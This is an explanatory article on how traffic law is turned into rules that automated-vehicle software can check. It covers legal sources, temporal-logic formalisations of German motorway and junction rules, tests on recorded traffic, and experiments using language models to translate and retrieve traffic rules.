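# Traffic law in automated vehicles: encoding the rules, resolving conflicts and assigning responsibility

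## What an automated vehicle needs to know about traffic law

An automated vehicle does all the driving itself, at least on some roads and in some conditions. It shares those roads with human drivers and has to obey the same traffic law. Legislators wrote that law for people and left much to a driver's eyesight and common sense. Engineers who want software to comply have to spell out what the law leaves to the driver, such as what to do when a street is blocked.

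Suppose a lorry has broken down on a two-way street with a solid centre line, which vehicles normally must not cross. A police officer beside the lorry waves traffic round it, over the line and into the oncoming lane. Most human drivers would look at the officer, check that nothing is coming, and go.

Nearly every step of that raises a legal question for a machine. One is whether the line forbids the manoeuvre. In Britain it may not, because Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a case study of Dutch law, treats much the same manoeuvre as illegal, though socially acceptable when nothing is coming. Traffic codes generally oblige road users to follow an officer's directions even against a line or a sign, but the software has to establish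 that the person giving them is an officer and not the lorry's driver. It also needs a rule for how long the permission lasts, such as whether the last signal still holds if a passing van hides the officer for two seconds.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a version of that problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one of its vehicles followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked the officer from view and there was a collision. Waymo changed the software and filed a recall in November 2026.

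### Perception, prediction and planning

Driving software is typically divided into perception, prediction and planning. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to build legal rules into each part.

Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the scene: which objects are there, where they are and how they are moving. Following traffic law requires finer categories than avoiding collisions does. Software has to tell a solid line from a broken one, and an officer from a pedestrian. Prakken's Dutch examples include rules that need more unusual categories, such as a ban on cutting across military columns and motorised funeral processions, and a duty to give way to people who move with difficulty. A digital map can supply the permanent signs and markings in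 advance, but it will lack recent changes and anything temporary. Perception errors can also make a vehicle follow the wrong rule. Manas and colleagues describe how small alterations to an image can lead a neural network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Many traffic rules require a vehicle to predict what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Under Dutch law, a road user may enter a railway crossing only if they can drive straight on and clear it completely, so the software must estimate whether the queue on the far side will move. Traffic law also helps with prediction, because people mostly follow it. Prakken suggests that a vehicle could first identify the type of road user, since cyclists and tram drivers have different duties, and then start from the expectation that they will obey the law. That expectation can't be too firm, because Dutch courts require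 motorists to anticipate mistakes by cyclists and pedestrians. One court remarked that in a large city like Amsterdam it is not unusual for people to cycle in the dark without lights, so a prediction module that assumed bicycles would be lit would probably fall short of the legal standard there.

The planner is the part of the software that selects a manoeuvre and then a trajectory, which is an exact path together with the speed at each moment. Manas and colleagues explain that many designs split this work between an upper layer, which picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change to the left, and a lower layer, which computes the trajectory. For each trajectory it considers, the planner needs the facts on which the rules depend, such as whether a wheel crosses the line, how large the gap to the car in front is, and whether the vehicle could still stop within the stretch of road it can see to be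 clear. It also needs the rules that apply at that spot. Prakken notes that earlier legal software mostly classified past events, whereas an automated vehicle has to classify what it will do in the next few seconds, often with no chance for a human to check the answer. Most of the cases are legally routine, which makes the task more manageable.

### Where the rules come from

The rules that a planner needs are spread across several sources. The most general are treaties, chiefly the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, in which states agreed to keep their road rules broadly alike so that drivers could cross borders. These treaties bind governments and apply to motorists mostly through national law. Not every state has joined both. The United States, for example, joined the Geneva convention but not the Vienna one.

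Most of the rules that govern driving are in national codes or, in the United States, state codes. The Dutch code has two layers. The Road Traffic Act 1994, a statute, contains very few instructions about driving. The broadest, Article 5, forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or might do so. A lower regulation, the Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990, sets out concrete duties about keeping right, giving way, lights and parking. Prakken finds this body of law small, stable and fairly precise compared with tax or social security law, which should make it easier to encode. But it still includes phrases such as keeping right "as much as possible", which he thinks must mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic, not as far right as the vehicle will physically fit. A computer has no direct way to evaluate "reasonable".

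Local orders add rules for particular places. A city or a road authority uses them to set the speed limit on a given street, reserve a lane for buses or close a road for a market. Signs and markings show where these orders apply, and the code gives those signs and markings legal force. Officers can temporarily override all of these rules with a gesture.

Court decisions are probably the easiest source for an engineering team to miss, because they appear neither on the street nor in the text of the code. Article 54 of the Dutch rules requires a driver who is reversing, pulling out or changing lanes to give way to all other traffic. The legislation did not settle whether this duty overrides the ordinary priority rules when the two conflict. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that it does.

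The sources also differ in how much notice they give. Engineers can load a national code into the software months ahead, and a local order perhaps days ahead. The vehicle may learn of a temporary sign or an officer's wave only through its sensors, seconds before it has to respond.

### Lawful, safe, answerable, liable

People arguing about an automated vehicle's behaviour often treat four questions as one: whether its trajectory was lawful, whether it was safe, who is answerable to the authorities for it, and who pays if it caused harm. These questions can easily have different answers.

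An automated vehicle can break the law by driving too cautiously. In 2015, police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for going too slowly. For safety, Google had capped its cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and a long queue had formed behind this one, which was travelling at 24 mph. California prohibits driving so slowly as to impede the normal and reasonable movement of traffic unless safe operation requires the lower speed, and the police evidently thought it did not. Prakken argues that the same conduct would violate Article 5 in the Netherlands.

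School buses are a more serious example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing by Waymo to the US vehicle safety regulator, describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing and its stop arm was still out. The law requires vehicles to wait until the signal ends, whether or not a child is nearby. A planner that checked only the vehicle's distance from pedestrians could therefore rate driving on as safe when it is illegal.

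The reverse case, a trajectory that is lawful but unsafe, is harder to construct than one might expect. A vehicle that enters a junction on a green light while a cyclist is plainly running the red has the right of way, even though it is about to hit the cyclist. In the Netherlands, however, Article 5 overrides the permission given by the green light when using it would cause danger, so the vehicle would be breaking the law. General clauses like this bring lawfulness closer to safety, but they also make lawfulness depend on a judgement about risk.

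The party answerable to the state is the one that receives the fine or the order, or loses the permit. For a human driver, it is usually obvious who that is. For an automated vehicle it may be the manufacturer, and a California officer can now report an alleged violation to the manufacturer in a notice of noncompliance. Other authorities can also respond to the same conduct. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its vehicles kept entering active construction zones, and Waymo filed a separate recall over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of them involved a collision or an injury, so by its account it had to answer to regulators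 even though there was no injured person to compensate.

Conversely, liability, the duty to pay for harm, can arise without a violation. Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle must pay for harm it causes to a pedestrian or cyclist, unless the owner can prove *force majeure*, roughly an event that no driver could reasonably have allowed for. Courts seldom accept that defence, and almost never when the victim is under 14. So if an automated vehicle hits a child who runs out from behind the broken-down lorry, its owner might have to pay even if the vehicle obeyed every rule while passing.

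### The word "driver"

Traffic codes place most of their duties on "the driver" and were written with a person in mind. The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. California's Vehicle Code defines a driver as a person who drives a vehicle or is in actual physical control of it. Read literally, these provisions mean that a car with nobody in the front seat either breaches the requirement to have a driver or has no one bound by a driver's duties.

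Since July 2022, a new article of the Vienna Convention, 34 *bis*, has treated the requirement of a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules and domestic law on its operation. This makes driverless operation possible under the treaty, but it does not identify who should count as the driver for a fine or a lawsuit. Prakken lists the obvious candidates as the human behind the wheel (if there is one), the vehicle, or the manufacturer.

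He also argues that engineers need not wait to learn who the law considers the driver. That question matters when a court or an officer classifies conduct afterwards, but engineers only need to make the vehicle keep to the right, whoever the law would blame if it didn't.

This seems correct for most rules of the road, but some duties were written for a driver with a human body. The Dutch rules require a driver to be able to stop within the distance "that he can see to be clear", so someone has to decide that the range of the sensors replaces his eyesight. Many codes also require a driver to give a name after a crash and to help the injured. The vehicle can't fulfil these duties by choosing a trajectory, so the company operating it has to arrange for people to do so.

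### Automated vehicles in use in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Its November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, and *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that it served 15 American cities at the end of October. Figures for California are the most detailed, because companies have to report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which draws on those reports, Waymo provided 4.08 million rides in the third quarter of 2026 and drove 33.3 million miles, nearly half of them without a passenger. Its remote operators, people outside the vehicle who can advise it, stepped in 161,824 times, or about four times for every hundred rides. Waymo has since stopped driving on freeways, first in California because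 of the ban and then, by its own decision, in the rest of the country.

Chinese companies also run large fleets. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), an announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, reports 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. That September, the company began carrying invited passengers in Zagreb with no human driver. 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. It is only testing in some of those cities. Apollo Go runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai, where traffic keeps right, and tests its vehicles in London and Hong Kong, where traffic keeps left.

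## Turning a legal text into a rule that software can check

A company that wants to run automated vehicles in a new country has to put that country's traffic rules into a form its software can evaluate. Copying the statute into code word for word can give the wrong answer, as the earlier example of the broken-down lorry shows when it is moved to Germany. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms* (Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues, 2025) expresses the two relevant German provisions in logic, keeping close to the text. One requires a driver who uses the left lane to pass an obstacle to let oncoming traffic through first. The other forbids crossing or straddling a solid line. Together they imply that an automated vehicle has to wait behind the lorry until someone removes it.

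German courts allow a vehicle to cross a solid line to pass an obstacle, as an unwritten exception to the rule. The exception doesn't cover overtaking, and a lorry that has merely stopped in traffic doesn't count as an obstacle. To apply the rule, the software therefore has to determine why a lorry has stopped.

### Four steps from statute to formula

In 1986, long before anyone needed traffic law as logic for cars, Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. In an early attempt for automated driving, *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff translated part of the Vienna Convention. They reasoned that if engineers could prove that a vehicle always obeyed the formal rules, nobody could hold it responsible for a collision. That claim is too strong for countries like the Netherlands, where an owner can be liable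 even if the vehicle broke no rule, but engineers still need precise rules.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) sets out a four-step method and applies it to German motorways. The first step is to collect all the sources that bear on a rule: the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and legal commentary. The second is to restate the rule in ordinary but precise language, including the situations in which it applies, so that lawyers can check the wording before anyone writes a formula. A single paragraph of the statute may split into several rules at this stage. For example, the German paragraph on following distance also restricts braking, so it becomes one rule about distance and another about braking without a reason.

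The third step is to define predicates, which are statements about the traffic scene that software can evaluate as true or false. "Is in front of" means the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than this vehicle's front bumper. "Is in the same lane as" means the two vehicles touch at least one common lane, so a car straddling a line counts as being in both lanes. The predicates are small and general enough to be reused in later rules.

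Finally, the team combines the predicates into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a stated time. Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic, whose operators can carry time limits. Software evaluates the formula on a trace, which is a series of snapshots of the traffic at successive moments. They use four operators:

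| Operator | Symbol | True at a given moment if the statement |
|---|---|---|
| always | G | holds from then until the end of the trace |
| eventually | F | holds at some moment from then on |
| previously | P | held at the moment just before |
| once | O | held at some moment in the past |

A time limit narrows the period that counts. "Eventually within 5 s (stopped)" is true now if the vehicle stops in the next five seconds.

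### The safe-distance rule, worked through

Section 4(1) of the German regulation generally requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. Maierhofer and colleagues restate this as a duty to keep far enough back to avoid a collision with any vehicle ahead in the same lane, even if one or more of them stop suddenly. They add that if another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the automated vehicle must restore the gap within a fixed time from the start of the cut-in. The legal sentence doesn't mention cutting in, but without this addition a vehicle would break the rule every time another driver cut in too closely.

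The restated rule needs a predicate for "keeps a safe distance", and that takes some mechanics. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*b* before it stops. The vehicle behind also travels *v* × *t* during its reaction time *t*, before its brakes act. Meanwhile the car ahead, braking at rate *c* from speed *w*, covers *w*²/2*c*. The gap has to make up the difference:

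safe distance = *v*²/2*b* − *w*²/2*c* + *v* × *t*

Suppose both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and the automated vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) takes 81.5 m. If both cars are travelling at that speed, their braking distances are equal, so the automated vehicle needs a gap of about 11 m to cover its reaction time. If the car ahead is travelling at 100 km/h, it stops in 48 m, and the automated vehicle, still at 130 km/h, needs a gap of about 44 m.

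Maierhofer and colleagues assume, slightly more cautiously, that the car ahead can brake harder, at 10.5 m/s² against 10 m/s² for the vehicle behind. If both are travelling at 130 km/h, this gives a safe distance of about 14 m. The assumption also keeps the formula valid, because the formula compares only where the two vehicles stop. If the vehicle behind could brake harder, the two might be closest while both were still moving, and the formula could miss a collision.

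With the predicate defined, the whole rule fits on one line. Here ¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "if the left side holds, the right side must hold too":

G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬ O within 3 s ( cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in ) ⇒ safe distance )

The inner bracket is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other car is cutting in but was not one snapshot earlier. A car counts as cutting in when it touches more than one lane, including the automated vehicle's lane, and is angled towards that vehicle's path. So the formula requires a safe distance from every car ahead in the lane unless that car began to cut in during the last three seconds.

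Suppose a car cuts in 5 m ahead of the automated vehicle at the same speed, when the required gap is 11 m. For three seconds the left side of the formula is false, so the rule counts as satisfied whatever the gap. If the automated vehicle slows gently, at 2 m/s², and the other car keeps its speed, the gap grows by 9 m to 14 m, and the vehicle is compliant when the grace period ends. But a vehicle that crept closer for two seconds and then braked hard in the third would also comply. To exclude this, an engineer would have to add a rule against closing the gap further during the grace period.

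### Which distance does the law require?

German drivers learn a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. At 130 km/h that is 65 m, nearly six times the 11 m from the formula. The result of the formula depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Assumptions, for a vehicle at 130 km/h | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Car ahead at the same speed, both brake at 8 m/s², reaction time 0.3 s | 11 m |
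| The same, but the vehicle behind manages only 7 m/s² | 22 m |
| The same as the first row, but with a reaction time of 1 s | 36 m |
| The same as the first row, but the car ahead is at 100 km/h | 44 m |
| The same as the first row, but the car ahead stops dead, as if it had hit a wall | 92 m |
| Half the speedometer reading | 65 m |

The statute contains none of these numbers. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, report from the legal commentaries that the required distance has no fixed value. The vehicle behind must be able to stop in time if the one ahead brakes in an emergency, which depends on the road surface, both speeds and, for human drivers, response time. By that test, 11 m could be lawful for a machine that actually reacts in 0.3 seconds and has brakes and tyres as good as those of the car in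 front. However, the machine will rarely have information about the other car's brakes and tyres.

Enforcement is less flexible. Germany's schedule of fines is based on the rule of thumb, and above 80 km/h penalties start when the gap falls below half of that distance, which is 32.5 m at 130 km/h. A driver 11 m behind another car at that speed would be well within the range for a fine. An authority might accept that a machine with faster reactions can follow more closely, but a company would be unwise to assume so. It would do better to run the formula with pessimistic braking values and treat the threshold for fines as the minimum gap.

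### Terms that call for judgement

Lawyers call a term open-textured if applying it requires judgement in the case at hand. "Sufficient distance" is one of the easier ones because the statute also states the distance's purpose. Many others have no such explanation, including several that Prakken lists from the Dutch rules. Drivers may sound the horn only to avert a threat of danger and may use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency. They must not make unnecessary noise or use full-beam headlights "at a short distance" behind another vehicle. At a yellow light they must stop unless they are so close that stopping "is not reasonably possible".

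Prakken suggests that software needs only a policy that keeps the vehicle within the law, not the full legal meaning of such a term. A vehicle that always dips its headlights 200 m behind another car will comply on any plausible reading of "a short distance". For yellow lights, a later formalisation of German law by the Munich group uses a braking limit. The vehicle must stop if it can do so before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, ignoring reaction time, it must stop if it is more than about 24 m from the junction when the light changes.

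Erring on the strict side works for headlights but not for the rule against impeding traffic, because a vehicle that keeps slowing down to be safe will eventually break it. German law forbids drivers from impeding traffic by driving too slowly without good reason. Maierhofer and colleagues treat a vehicle as impeding traffic if no slow vehicle is holding it up and it drives at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the highest speed available to it. They assume a suggested speed of about 130 km/h on a motorway without a speed limit, so a car there breaks the rule at about 78 km/h or less.

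That threshold is meant for motorways and does not suit other roads. With a tolerance of 15 m/s, the Google car that police stopped on a 35 mph road could have slowed from 24 mph to about 1.5 mph without breaking the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes another definition, by DeCastro and colleagues, which compares the vehicle's speed with the average speed of the vehicles around it. The Google car could also pass this test, since the cars queuing behind it had to travel at its speed.

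Courts sometimes supply a number that the legal text lacks. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher speed" than the vehicle being overtaken, and courts have set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too. They also found no legal figure for dense traffic, in which drivers need not keep right, and settled on eight or more other vehicles within 20 m. Maierhofer and colleagues label all the thresholds they list "user-defined", including the three seconds after a cut-in.

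At present, the people who write the software make many of these decisions. Prakken would prefer industry and government to develop common standards, and mentions another possible source, the internal guidelines that insurers use to settle liability among themselves. Anyone judging a system should ask for its list of thresholds and the reason for each, because a vehicle can satisfy every formula and still drive unlawfully if the thresholds are too lenient.

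### Testing the formulas on human drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording of a vehicle lasts only several seconds. The share of vehicles that complied varied widely from rule to rule:

| Rule | Vehicles complying |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
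| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| No U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these together | 36.6% |

They wrote another rule about making room for vehicles that join from a slip road. The drone recordings contained no slip roads, so they tested it on a separate scenario, in which one vehicle broke the rule and two complied.

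The perfect scores show only that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, because nobody in the recordings stopped or turned round and no congestion called for an emergency lane. The figure for impeding traffic reflects the generous threshold. The result for safe distance is more informative. More than a third of the vehicles followed too closely at some point, even though the formula assumes a reaction time shorter than any human driver's. An automated vehicle that kept to this rule would drive more cautiously than many of the vehicles around it.

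How researchers count violations also affects the result. Esterle and colleagues tested their own formulas on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in the German scenario and about 4% in the Chinese one. Because these figures measure a share of time and not a share of vehicles, they look much better than those of Maierhofer and colleagues, even though Esterle's team assumed a longer reaction time of one second. Similarly, unsafe lane changes took up very little of the whole recording, although about a quarter of all lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

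### Junctions

Junctions are harder to formalise than motorways, and more accidents happen there. In Germany in 2019, priority mistakes accounted for 17.6% of car accidents and a group of manoeuvres that includes turning and reversing for another 18.9%, compared with 16.1% for following too closely. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) cites these figures as its reason for extending the method to junctions. It sets out five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, giving way to traffic with priority, and turning left across oncoming traffic.

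One way to decide who goes first is to give each approach to a junction a number based on its sign and the direction in which the vehicle will leave. Going straight on along a priority road usually scores 5. An approach without a sign scores 3, one with a give-way sign scores 2 and one with a stop sign scores 1. The vehicle with the higher number has priority, and if the numbers are equal, the vehicle on the right goes first.

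The vehicle without priority must not "endanger" the other, which is another open-textured term. To avoid endangering the other under the formula, it must not be in the area where their paths cross if the other will arrive within one second, and it must stay out for half a second after the other has left. It also must not make the other brake at 1 m/s² or more when the gap between them is 15 m or less.

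The team tested these rules on more than 2,000 vehicles, some recorded at two German junctions and some simulated. At the real junctions, almost everyone gave way correctly. About 90% of all vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign, so compliance among those that did was lower. Offenders typically rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. In the simulated traffic, 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

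The formulas leave out much of what a vehicle encounters at a real city junction, including pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police officers, and they assume that nothing blocks the vehicle's view. A developer could use them for priority between cars but would have to write most of the rules that protect pedestrians.

### Other ways to write the rules

Researchers use several languages, including metric temporal logic, to encode traffic law. These languages differ in what they can express and in what a computer can check.

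Esterle and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which suits rules about the order of events, such as vehicles from two lanes taking turns where one lane ends. It cannot directly express durations, such as a three-second grace period. They write each rule as a premise and a conclusion, and add its exceptions to the premise. "No passing on the right", for example, applies only if the vehicle is not in an acceleration lane or dense traffic, among other conditions. Standard software can turn such a formula into a program that checks the traffic snapshot by snapshot and reports violations.

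Both of these logics give a yes-or-no answer. Signal temporal logic can also show by how much a vehicle met or broke a rule, because it works with the measurements themselves. Suppose the required gap is 11 m and the actual gap in four successive snapshots is 20, 13, 9 and 12 m. The margins are +9, +2, −2 and +1 m. For "always", the result is the smallest margin, −2 m, so the vehicle broke the rule by 2 m at the worst moment. For "eventually", the result is the largest margin. When two conditions must both hold, the result is the smaller of their margins, and when either is enough, it is the larger.

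Reversing the sign of a negative result and counting any positive result as zero gives a violation score, which measures how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. A planner can use this score to prefer a small violation to a large one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this logic to choosing trajectories. But the standard score ignores how long a violation lasts, so being 2 m too close for an instant counts the same as being that close for a minute. And if a rule combines a distance with a speed, someone has to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second.

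The languages described so far help to check what a vehicle does. A theorem prover, software that verifies mathematical proofs, can check the checking software itself. Rizaldi and colleagues applied the theorem prover Isabelle to the German overtaking rules. They proved, for example, that their program for detecting when a vehicle moves into the next lane always gives the answer their definition requires, and Isabelle then generated code from the verified program. Such a proof does not show that the definition matches the law. Rizaldi's team defined overtaking as changing lane, passing and returning to the original lane, but Esterle and colleagues point to German court rulings under which passing is enough. A driver who passes a lorry and stays in the left lane has therefore overtaken it under those rulings, but the verified program will not detect an overtaking.

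Software can also check whether the rules are consistent with one another. This is one aim of the Digital Highway Code, a project to produce a machine-readable version of traffic rules, starting with Britain's Highway Code. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) represents each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks and conditions for moving between them. In the diagram for Rule 170, on entering a junction, the vehicle moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" and then spends some time checking for a safe gap. If it finds one, it enters; otherwise, it checks again. The paper proposes using a model checker, software that can explore every sequence of states that two such diagrams allow together, to find situations in which one rule permits what another forbids, such as a red light with a sign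 that allows turning. It does not yet carry out this check.

In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, Schwammberger and Alves (2021) express the "safe gap" using a spatial logic from their earlier work. With it, they can state that there is free road between the vehicle and the junction, followed by a free stretch of junction at least as long as the car. The logic simplifies a good deal. For example, it treats a pedestrian who is about to cross as a fixed object that blocks the full width of the road.

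Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) also reason about space in *MakSafe*. They argue that many formal methods can miss events because they check the traffic only at regular intervals, so their program calculates the stretch of road that each vehicle will cover between one decision and the next. In their example, a car nearing the end of its lane can continue into either of two lanes. Going left is safe, but going right would bring it within two seconds of hitting a slower car. One check takes well under a millisecond. The program assumes that surrounding vehicles keep their present acceleration, so its answer can be wrong if a driver brakes unexpectedly.

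Lawmaps are the easiest of these tools for a lawyer to read. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, rewrite a rule in structured English with the words IF, EXCEPT, THEN and ELSE, convert it into an equation using AND, OR and NOT, and draw the result as a flowchart. They used the method to assess three ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems against 23 British road rules. For example, all three cars sounded a warning when someone in the front unfastened a seat belt while the car was moving, but none switched off its driver assistance. Lawmaps have no built-in way to express time, so they suit rules about who must do what better than rules about manoeuvres. A logic of duties can also name the person responsible. Chan, Li and colleagues, in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*,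 distinguish the person in charge of an action from the person who carries it out, which could matter when a passenger has to fasten a seat belt.

Sasdelli and colleagues warn that the time needed to check whether a manoeuvre is legal can grow exponentially as a formalisation becomes more detailed. This is a worst case for searching among possibilities, and evaluating a formula on a trajectory that the planner has already computed takes far less work. They also warn that each translation from one formal language into another can introduce unnoticed errors.

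### Finding a wrong translation

The Lawmaps work appears to contain such an error. In the structured English, the third seat-belt rule covers children who are at least three years old *and* are either under 14 or under 1.35 m tall. In the published equation, the "and" has become an "or". If a two-year-old rides in a taxi that has no child seat, the equations both allow the child to travel unrestrained and require the child to wear an adult belt. McLachlan and colleagues checked that each equation had a matching path through the flowchart, but this could not reveal a mistake already in the equation. Testing the equations on a few passengers of different ages would have revealed it.

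Errors in temporal formulas can be less visible. Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap. Schwammberger and Alves quote an earlier version of this rule in linear temporal logic, which roughly means that the vehicle is stopped until there is a safe gap that lasts until it enters the junction. But by the standard definition, "A until B" is already true if B holds at the start. If the road is empty when the vehicle arrives, the gap is already there, and the vehicle can drive straight through without violating the formula. Linear temporal logic can express the requirement to stop, for example as "does not enter until it has stopped".

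The Munich group's formula avoids this problem. Before a vehicle crosses the line at a stop sign, it must have stood still for three seconds less than a metre before the line. In a simple test case, where a car rolls slowly through an empty junction, the two formulas give different results. Maierhofer and colleagues built scenarios of this kind for all five of their junction rules, because recorded traffic may not contain the situation that exposes a mistake. In one, a car runs a red light while the others stop, and the formula should flag only that car. Test cases with known answers will become more important as researchers begin to automate the translation. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), for example, turns traffic rules into the logic-programming language Prolog.

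Esterle and colleagues also used recorded traffic to find errors in their predicates, which they corrected step by step. They suggest that if nearly everyone breaks a rule nearly all the time, the formula is probably wrong. But if 37% of drivers fail the safe-distance rule, they may be driving too close or the formula may be too strict, and someone has to look at individual cases to find out.

Recordings might also have raised doubts about the formula for the solid line, because it would have flagged every driver who crossed the line to pass a broken-down lorry as an offender. Someone who knew the court decisions would still have been needed to confirm that the formula, not the drivers, was wrong.

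## Using language models to find and translate the rules that apply

Specialists wrote the formulas in the previous section by hand, and those formulas cover only a few parts of German law. A company that runs automated vehicles in fifteen American cities needs many more rules, which come from state codes, city regulations and court decisions. Many of these rules never appear on a sign. Garrett, Ma and Monteiro (2024), in *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook*, a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, give as examples default speed limits, permission to turn right on red, and "move over" laws, which apply when police or emergency workers are present.

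Human drivers manage with a handbook, experience and a sense of what others expect. *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (2026) points out that driving software has to account for the legal requirements explicitly. The requirements also change, and each amendment takes effect on a particular date.

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, might take over some of this work because they can process legal text. Researchers have used them to translate provisions into logic, to find the provisions that apply to a scene while the vehicle is driving, and to work out in advance what the law requires in each kind of scene.

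### Translating provisions into logic

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) used language models to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, the language the Munich group used for motorways. The prompt listed the logical operators and gave two worked examples, each of which split a rule into parts, turned the parts into predicates and combined them into a formula. The team prepared 50 rules with reference formulas, ran the model five times on each rule and took the majority answer. An answer counted as correct if it meant the same as the reference.

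GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, translated 35 of the 48 rules correctly (72.9%), but only 21 (43.8%) when the examples left out the intermediate steps. Most of the mistakes involved words like "and" and "or". For example, one rule tells drivers to give way to certain pedestrians and cyclists "at roundabouts and crossroads", but the formula needs "or" because a vehicle is never at both at once. All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical, so a syntax checker would have caught none of its errors.

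Some of the reference material is also questionable. German law allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. Before testing the models, the team replaced vague phrases like this with concrete ones, in this case a speed below the maximum limit. A vehicle driving just under the limit in thick fog would satisfy the formula but break the law. Another rule requires a vehicle to signal for *t* seconds before overtaking. Under the paper's definition of the operator, the reference formula is true if the indicator was on at any moment in that period, so a single flash would satisfy it, and a model that reproduced the formula exactly would get full marks.

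*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* tests a newer model, GPT-4.1, on twenty rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line. Following the prompt, the model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions, then describes the road layout implicit in the rule, such as two lanes with opposing traffic, and finally writes the rule in Prolog. It translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly with this prompt, and 12 with a prompt that only gave 19 example translations.

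A correct translation may still be of little use to a vehicle. One of the twenty rules lets a driver cross the solid line "only in exceptional cases". The model's translation counted as correct, but the rule leaves open whether a broken-down lorry is such a case. The model also wrote predicates such as "safe distance" without a figure in metres. Because Prolog has no built-in way to express time, the model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into fixed prohibitions.

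### Looking up the rules while driving

A vehicle could also consult the legal text as it drives, without using formulas. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a system around GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images. The model describes the scene from the vehicle's cameras, and a search program uses the description to find relevant passages in a collection of legal documents. The search compares meaning as well as keywords, first picking the most relevant paragraphs and then the best five sentences.

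GPT-4o then goes through the actions available to the vehicle, such as turning left at the current speed or while slowing down. It separates binding rules from safety advice and labels each action as compliant or non-compliant, and as safe or unsafe. The system recommends the actions that are both compliant and safe, and cites the rules it used.

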